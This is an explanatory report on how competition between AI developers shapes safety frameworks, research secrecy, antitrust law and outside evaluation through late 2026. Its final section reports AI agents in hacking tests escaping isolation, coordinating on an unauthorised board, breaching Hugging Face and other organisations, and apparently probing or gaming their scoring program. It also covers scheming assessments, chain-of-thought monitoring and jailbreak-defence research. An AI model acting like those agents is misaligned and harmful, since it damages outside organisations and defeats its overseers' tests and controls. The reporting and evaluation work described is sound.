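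Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. They mainly promised to test for known ones, such as biological weapons and hacking. Outsiders could add most to a safety team's knowledge by helping to look for unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, which they warn could allow standards to weaken across the industry. But their scores cannot show how much competition contributed. They rated companies' written commitments, not whether staff followed them, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. It is also hard to infer causes from a single round of ratings. Anthropic may have scored higher than Cohere because it had more money, because its founders cared more about safety, or because governments gave it more attention. Raters would need to score the same companies repeatedly and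 compare changes in the scores with how close each company's rivals were.

New laws could complicate such a comparison. California can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company might respond by making its promises vaguer or adding more exceptions for what rivals do, even if its practice stayed the same. Its score would then fall for reasons that had little to do with competition.

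### When the rules changed

Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing the dates of framework changes with events, and this test has given mixed results so far. OpenAI's revision of April 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026 both let the company's commitments depend more on what rivals do. Anthropic explicitly gave rivalry as its reason. OpenAI mentioned the growing number of developers, but also said that its models were close to being able to cause severe harm and that it had learned from a year of experience.

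Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI next began rewriting its framework after its unreleased model Astra came close to the critical threshold for hacking ability. The company's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. It also paused some training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Competitive pressure alone would probably have led to cheaper and faster work, so the alarming discovery seems to have mattered more in this case. OpenAI had partly planned the revision, since it said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the critical level.

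In late July 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had assessed the most severe risks, and divided the work on biology and hacking among other teams, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). The company kept its Preparedness Framework. Specialists who work alongside product staff may find it easier to get their findings used, but no single team now has the job of looking for the worst outcomes. The report did not link the decision to competition.

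OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document, covers the company's legal duties, including those under European law. It states that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. A rival's carelessness might lead OpenAI to reduce those extra precautions, but it would not change the company's legal duties. As legislators require more of every developer, a clause about rivals can affect fewer precautions.

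## Secrecy and the exchange of research between AI developers, 2019 to 2026

Frameworks and system cards contain only part of what a developer knows about its models. Safety teams at other companies learn some of the rest from research papers, and each developer decides what its papers include.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its traditional publishing but make sharing safety research more important. In February 2019, the company announced GPT-2, a language model, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full version that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

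In 2020 OpenAI still disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the mix of text used to train it. GPT-4's technical report, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing "the competitive landscape" and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was unusually open for an executive about how rivalry had reduced what his company published. He told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later.

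Most of the details OpenAI left out would have helped a competitor build a model. It still published a long system card describing dangerous answers that testers had obtained. Secrecy about capability may even reduce the danger in a close race, as it did in a theoretical model by Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic made a related argument in 2023, saying that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it did not want to speed up progress.

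A safety team may need to know how a rival trained a model to understand the faults in its own. Suppose a team finds that its chatbot has started to agree with users' delusions. If a rival had the same problem and had published its training method, the team could check whether a step common to both methods was responsible. Otherwise, it would have to run its own experiments to find the cause, probably while product staff were waiting for the next release.

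### Papers that companies held back

In 2017 Google published the paper on the transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and most other language models. In February 2023 Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to two unnamed people who spoke to the Washington Post.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research, citing seven unnamed current and former research scientists. The company had begun to delay "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper that made Google's Gemini model look worse than GPT-4, and had blocked another on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it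 might have looked like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind denied that it blocked papers on vulnerabilities and said it gave affected companies time to fix the vulnerabilities before publication.

The ChatGPT paper is the most relevant case because OpenAI's safety team could have used its findings directly, but it is also the least certain because it depends on one anonymous employee's account, which someone else disputed. Even if the account is right, Google could have told OpenAI about the vulnerabilities privately.

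WIRED, citing four unnamed people, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left the company, had complained in an internal message that his team was becoming an advocate for it. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. The reported reluctance could reflect a wish to avoid bad publicity or regulation, which a company might have even without close rivals.

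A delayed paper can matter a great deal when models change quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released about ten weeks apart. At that pace, if a paper were delayed by six months, a developer could release two more models with a flaw described in the paper before its safety team read about it. The team might find the flaw itself in the meantime, but it wouldn't know to look for it. University researchers also build on company papers, so when a company withholds a paper, follow-up studies may not get done. Even a safety team that read every paper it could find would then have a narrower range of work to read.

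### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The questions cover the data and computing power behind a model, its risks and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
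| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 95 |

The average rose by 21 points between the first two editions and then lost most of that gain. Part of the rise came from a change in method. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many companies disclosed new facts when they did. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions and some of the companies they assessed, so the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable either. Among the companies in both of these later editions, Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, much more than the average.

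Competition intensified over this period, but the scores do not follow it closely. The average rose during the first year and a half after ChatGPT's launch, when companies were hurrying to catch up with OpenAI. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include several of the closest rivals, mostly scored in the middle. IBM scored highest, and xAI and Midjourney lowest, at 14. The researchers suggested that the forum's members wanted to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but had little reason to lead. The index also awards points for many facts that a rival's safety team would not need, such as details of the labour behind the training data, so a 20-point fall could deprive that team of a lot of useful information or almost none.

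### Emergencies and closed projects

According to the theory of threat rigidity, leaders under threat will take more control and restrict information both inside and outside the company. Two developers have declared an emergency, which gave their leaders an obvious occasion to do so.

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". The newspaper had obtained a memo and a recording showing that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had redirected several groups to work on AI products. Pichai later said that he had not issued a code red himself. A month later the newspaper described slides proposing a "green lane" to speed up approval by the staff who checked whether products were fair and ethical. Google also planned to let product teams do some of their own reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk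 it would accept.

Google's response fits Staw, Sandelands and Dutton's theory only partly. In line with the theory, senior executives took over decisions about products. But the proposed change to reviews would have spread control to more people, while giving the specialist reviewers less time and influence. Google also moved staff quickly, so it showed little rigidity in its use of resources.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a code red in December 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3. In an internal memo reported by The Wall Street Journal and The Information, he told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, postponed work on advertising and on shopping and health agents, and set up a daily call for those responsible for the improvements. He also encouraged temporary transfers between teams. These steps are clear signs of centralisation. The reports contained little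 about the safety team, so they don't show whether it met fewer outsiders or lost influence.

Companies can also restrict what their own staff know. The Financial Times reported in July 2025, again citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had divided sensitive projects into "tents". While the o1 model was in development, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. Under such a rule, a safety researcher who was not on the project might not know which outside expert to consult, or might be unable to tell the expert what the model could do. The newspaper linked the tighter security to fears of foreign spying, particularly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model. Such fears are hard to separate from commercial rivalry when the suspected spy is also a competitor.

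In July 2025, shortly after leaving OpenAI, Calvin French-Owen described the company as very secretive. He had worked there for about a year as an engineer and helped launch its coding agent, Codex. He said he couldn't tell people in detail what he was working on, and that staff had different permissions in the company's messaging system. He attributed the secrecy to the intense attention OpenAI received, and said he often read company news in the press before hearing it internally.

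But he also described research as unusually bottom-up, with small groups starting projects without asking permission. He thought more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed, mostly on practical risks such as self-harm and biological weapons. He wrote that OpenAI should publish more of this work. His account is valuable because he put his name to it and had no obvious grievance. It is still the impression of one product engineer who did not work on the safety team, and it predates the code red. If he was right about the unpublished work, safety teams elsewhere lacked research that OpenAI had already done.

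### What company papers cite and study

Even without information from insiders, citations can show which outside work researchers use. Gnewuch, Wahle, Ruas and Gipp (2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, with about 1.8 million references. Large technology firms funded less than 2 per cent of the papers from 2015 and more than 11 per cent of those from 2020.

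The industry-funded papers cited a higher proportion of industry-funded work than the other papers did, and the work they cited was more recent. A safety team with the same habits might keep up with the latest methods but miss an older study of, for example, how operators stop noticing alarms.

Some increase in insularity would happen even if researchers' attitudes didn't change. If everyone cited at random, industry-funded work would receive about 2 per cent of references when industry funded 2 per cent of papers, and about 11 per cent when it funded 11 per cent. The comparison with other papers from the same period partly corrects for this. But a company that works on large language models will tend to cite the few organisations that can afford to train them, and will cite recent papers because the subject is new.

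The study did not measure competitive pressure, and its data end in 2022, just as companies began competing over chatbots. It also counted company-funded papers, so some came from university researchers. Researchers don't cite everything they read, and a safety team can act on a jailbreak described in a blog post without writing a paper.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked at which safety questions companies study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 on safety and reliability, about one in eight. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities.

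Companies increasingly concentrated their research on problems they can study before a release, such as how to train a model to follow instructions and how to test it. They paid less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Strauss and colleagues also found gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation and addictive features. Outsiders would struggle to fill these gaps alone, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products.

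Competition may be one reason for this pattern, since testing before release helps a company launch a product, while a paper on addictive features could embarrass it. But companies might choose the same subjects because their safety frameworks require those tests, or because lawyers worry that a paper about harm to users could become evidence in court. Comparing companies with universities does not show which reason applies, because the two also differ in money, data and purpose. A better test would compare the same company's papers before and after a rival caught up with it, including those it decided not to publish.

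### What rivals still exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is the main channel for private exchange. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. A company that discovered a new way to get biological weapons advice out of its model could warn the others without publishing the method.

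Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that the forum has released very few details of how this sharing works. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged, or whether a warning has ever changed a release. The agreement shows that close competitors were willing to set up a channel, but not how much they have used it. It also doesn't cover developers outside the forum, such as xAI.

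Researchers at rival companies also write papers together. In July 2025 more than 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published a paper on reading a model's chain of thought to detect bad intentions. They warned that future training methods could make this text less informative and urged developers to preserve it. A few months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and similar attacks. Their attacks beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the inventors of most of the defences had reported almost no successful attacks. Neither paper required a company to reveal much about its own products, which may be why the companies could collaborate on them. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025 by testing each other's released models.

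People also carry knowledge between companies when they change jobs. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic. He said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Nicholas Carlini, an expert on attacking AI models, moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025. He said DeepMind's leaders did not support the security research he wanted to do.

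Staff movement between developers is uneven. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks technology staff, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. A company that hires a rival's researcher learns about unpublished failed experiments, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. The rival may lose knowledge, and may respond by dividing projects into more closed groups. Asija and Ringov's finding that fear of losing knowledge can make research less dynamic suggests that this response has a drawback.

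### What antitrust law forbids

Competitors who cooperate also have to consider antitrust law, which protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on such agreements, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

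Felstead applies these rules to several kinds of safety cooperation. The table's versions of a pause come from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to stop work when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities.

| What developers do | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models or exchange incident reports | Unlikely to raise serious concerns |
| Include release dates or pricing plans in what they exchange | Could help them collude |
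| One developer pauses by itself | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Several sign a contract to pause if one model fails | Considerable risk of *per se* illegality |
| Each agrees to pause when a shared auditor reports a failure | Risky, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help their defence |
| All pause because a law requires it | Legal |

A developer can usually share information about a hazard with rivals more safely than it can agree with them on a response. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a rival that tests an unreleased model learns how capable the model is and may guess when it will launch. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only those of each other's models that were already on sale, but a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it equally well.

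Felstead worries mainly that uncertainty deters companies from cooperation that courts would probably allow. A private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case can collect three times the actual damages. Suppose a developer expects to gain $5 million from exchanging incident reports, and its lawyers see a 2 per cent chance of losing a case with $100 million in actual damages. The expected cost is 2 per cent of $300 million, or $6 million, so the developer keeps its reports to itself. If it were liable only for the actual damages, the expected cost would fall to $2 million and it would share the reports.

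The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already offers roughly this protection to joint research projects that notify the authorities, and guarantees that courts will judge them by weighing their effects on competition (the "rule of reason"). It excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect most agreements to pause AI development. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, likewise finds only partial protection for agreements to slow development.

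The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The guidelines had offered "safety zones", for example to companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped the leading AI developers. The two agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not yet issued one, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral.

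Legal uncertainty cannot fully explain why developers withhold information from each other. The forum's members signed their agreement three months after the guidelines were withdrawn. In September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company needed no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, has also said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption, as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Developers that want more certainty can already ask the department to review a specific plan in advance.

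### The proposed US exemption

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in July 2026. The bill would protect companies that exchange information about certain AI risks in good faith. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department in writing of the risk and the planned restriction. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it had acted for safety and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served another purpose. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall danger.

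The exemption would apply to weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models, loss of human control and AI that improves itself in dangerous ways. It would probably not cover a chatbot that encouraged an eating disorder, or most of the medical and addictive uses that Strauss and colleagues found companies were neglecting. Sharing information about those harms could still be legal, but it would not have the exemption's extra protection.

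A company that received information would have to limit its use of that information for other purposes. This limit is reasonable because a warning about a rival's model may also reveal how the model works. But it might prevent the safety team from telling product engineers everything it had learned, so a law meant to help companies share information could make sharing within each company harder. The public would learn little because the Justice Department would have to keep notices of planned delays secret.

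Supporters of the Banks-Schiff bill disagree somewhat about its purpose. A press release from Sen. Jim Banks' office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), presents it mainly as protection against Chinese espionage and quotes a Google executive who supports it. In the same release, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says companies would "lose the excuse for staying silent", which suggests he doubts that the law is the only thing keeping them silent.

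Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an antitrust exemption and accused AI companies of "moat digging", meaning trying to keep out new competitors. Some smaller technology companies share that worry, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The concern is stronger for agreements about delays than for warnings about hazards. Established developers could choose a safety standard that a newcomer cannot afford to meet, but it is harder to see how telling a newcomer about a jailbreak would keep it out.

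By early December 2026 there was no sign that the exemption had become law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) lists the Senate bill as still with the Judiciary Committee. Its sponsors had also tried to attach the exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that bill earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable, relaying Bloomberg, cited one unnamed person as saying the defence bill included it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that lawmakers were still arguing on 1 December over what to put in the final defence bill, so the earlier reports do not establish that the exemption stayed in. If neither bill creates the exemption before this Congress ends in early January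 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

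## Outside scrutiny after the AI agent incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, the month the antitrust bill reached the Senate, the public learned that AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations' computer systems. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, for example by writing and running programs. These agents were taking tests of hacking ability that should have kept them away from outside computers, and neither developer meant them to attack anyone.

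### Who noticed first

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

Hugging Face is a technology company that can investigate an attack on its own systems. A dentist's office might have missed the attack or blamed an ordinary criminal. If developers depend on victims to tell them what their agents have done, they will hear mostly from those with the most technical skill.

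Anthropic itself announced its incidents on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that three Claude models got into the systems of three organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The earliest test took place in April, at least three months before the announcement. One of the models published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

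Anthropic's announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's. Either Anthropic had known about the older breaches for some time, or it found them by going back through its records. If the news about OpenAI prompted that search, Anthropic learned from a rival's failure, as some rocket makers did. The dates fit that explanation, but also an investigation that Anthropic had already begun.

### What investigators added

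METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, documented the attack on Hugging Face. By early October METR was also investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In such cases, METR's methods include reading transcripts of the agents' actions, interviewing employees and studying the training that might have encouraged the behaviour. This is much broader than most pre-release tests, in which outsiders mainly question the finished model.

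METR's report of 26 August described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the program that scored them worked, and were less interested in stealing the answers, whereas Tom's Guide describes them as trying to cheat on their test. A developer that thought its agents wanted the answers might just hide the answers better, while one that accepted METR's explanation would ask why training had made the agents so interested in their scores.

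Because METR published its findings, other developers could use them too. Dario Amodei cited the report in September as one of his two main reasons for wanting AI progress to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that agents with similar tendencies but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. METR's account of one attack can't confirm his forecast. He also wrote that every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it, and conceded that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

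His other reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than developers' ability to understand and control their models.

### The pledges of September

Amodei proposed three steps in an essay dated 12 September. Developers would host embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products.

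Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. This is an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practice pressures its rivals to match it. It also fits Cyert and March's account of how rivals can raise a company's target. On 29 September, several leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House that encouraged them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

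Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms with them. Those negotiations took up much of the autumn.

| | Pledged in September | Agreed or begun by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Continuing and much like an employee's | OpenAI agreed to pilots lasting weeks or months, without access to staff messages. Anthropic had begun work with evaluators, but had announced its first one before settling the details of access. |
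| Task | Check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine training | OpenAI's four assessors each have a narrower question to answer. |
| Publication | Evaluators publish their main findings without editorial control | OpenAI can redact confidential information. Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. |

### OpenAI's four assessors

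OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether its models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. Transluce has six weeks to examine how good the company's own alignment tests are at checking whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Goodfire will study the calculations inside models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

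Several of these assessments are longer and deeper than the tests before earlier releases. For instance, METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and could not examine its training records. Under the new agreement, METR can sample model versions saved during training, records of what the model did, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. It can also set its own priorities within the chosen run.

METR had wanted to examine more than one training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour and asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main job Amodei had described. He is glad the work is happening but doesn't think it meets Altman's promise.

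Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

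When management arranges the meetings between outside assessors and employees, the assessors are less likely to hear about problems they didn't know to ask about. An employee who remembers an odd result from last spring might mention it over lunch but not in such a meeting. Von Arx said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more people.

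Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding makes it look bad. Readers of the final reports should therefore be able to tell that something is missing, but not what.

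Transluce and OpenAI have said they intend to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027. It would include information on how test results influence decisions to release models, which outsiders rarely get to see.

### Employees who talk to outsiders

By October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this and said that working closely with independent safety organisations remained a core part of its work.

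Outsiders can't easily judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. But the dismissals could reduce the flow of information even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. An employee who isn't sure what they are allowed to share may say nothing to an evaluator, even about things the company would have been willing to disclose.

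Balesni also said he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised far more. He is in a dispute with his former employer, but the November agreements are consistent with his account.

### Anthropic's first evaluator

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and has discussed pilots with non-profit organisations, which would use their own money.

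Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An honest evaluator from Accenture could still know that a damaging report might lose their colleagues a valuable partnership. OpenAI's choices raise a milder version of the same concern. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks more like contract work.

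Both developers first chose outside reviewers they already knew. Anthropic chose a business partner, and OpenAI's four assessors include METR. Problemistic search and threat rigidity both predict that organisations will make familiar choices in the first months after a failure, so these appointments don't support one theory over the other.

### Rivalry in the contracts

The negotiations are some of the most direct evidence so far that rivalry limits what outsiders can learn about AI developers. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to competitors. The same people said that as recently as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said in September that evaluators should be free of editorial control,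 and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' sources were anonymous, and the companies describe the talks differently. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. One source thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

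To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators discussed having employees watch the evaluators work, or barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Either measure would protect trade secrets, but the ban would leave developers with fewer evaluators in a field that already has few specialists. If there were four suitable evaluators and three developers, each developer could use all four without the ban, but with it they would have an average of between one and two each.

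A ban would also make it harder for an evaluator to notice that two companies had the same problem. But it would not necessarily stop an evaluator from working for one rival after another. METR published a long review of Anthropic on 5 November, and OpenAI announced its agreement with METR eleven days later.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR examined whether Anthropic was developing models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic had started the review process earlier in the year and treats it as separate from its pledge of embedded evaluators. METR studied internal data over about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR called its access to the data unprecedented.

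METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and thought AI had caused most of the acceleration. It cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks. At the time, Anthropic had not released its most capable models. Including the newest of them raised the estimate from roughly 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. An outsider who could test only public models would have had trouble seeing how fast the company was progressing.

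The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people often misjudge their own productivity. But it could be roughly right without contradicting METR's estimate of 1.9. If AI made 55 per cent of the work of building a model 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

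METR also compared what it saw with the risk report Anthropic published in August, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Without METR's access, another developer's safety team or a government official could have read Anthropic's report carefully and still underestimated the acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote about the review as a reader, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's conditional promises to delay depend partly on whether automated research has doubled the pace of progress. METR's confidence interval includes values above and below two, so the estimate alone doesn't establish whether the pace has doubled.

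METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than it considered ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

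McCandlish's argument has some force, because the cause of the speedup reveals both a hazard and a rival's progress. Armstrong and colleagues' race model also gives a reason for caution about disclosing how capable competitors are. But only Anthropic can see how much of the removed text would have helped a competitor, and it had a commercial interest in removing more than safety required. The review gave METR a more detailed view, while everyone else got a few numbers and a trusted organisation's opinion of evidence they couldn't see.

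### The delay announced on 30 November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and called for laws requiring them. He also said the company would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next leading model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would begin in January instead of November, or later if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety.

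Dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run models, had already moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. According to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, more than 100 others were to follow, including some senior technical leaders. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, a number Amodei called typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

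Amodei described the delay as an effort to meet a higher standard and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He called six weeks a substantial concession because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead over Anthropic's closest rival, or about 15 per cent of a nine-month lead over Chinese developers. At the pace METR measured, Anthropic would give up about as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in eleven weeks.

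The delay covers pretraining, so Anthropic could still improve models that had already passed that stage. Unreleased models had also finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October, the last of these around the time of Amodei's first essay or later. This shows how much development can continue while a company argues for a slower pace, though it is consistent with the essay, which said pacing did not mean halting training.

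Amodei proposed that all developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model with much greater abilities in any research meant to make later models more capable. Acting alone, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait, which it may extend. Given how quickly the three unreleased models followed each other, a wait of 60 to 90 days might have kept each one out of such research until the next was nearly ready. A 14-day wait would have made much less difference.

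Meanwhile, commercial pressure continued. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down. Amodei acknowledges that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that taking the lead speeds up the whole field.

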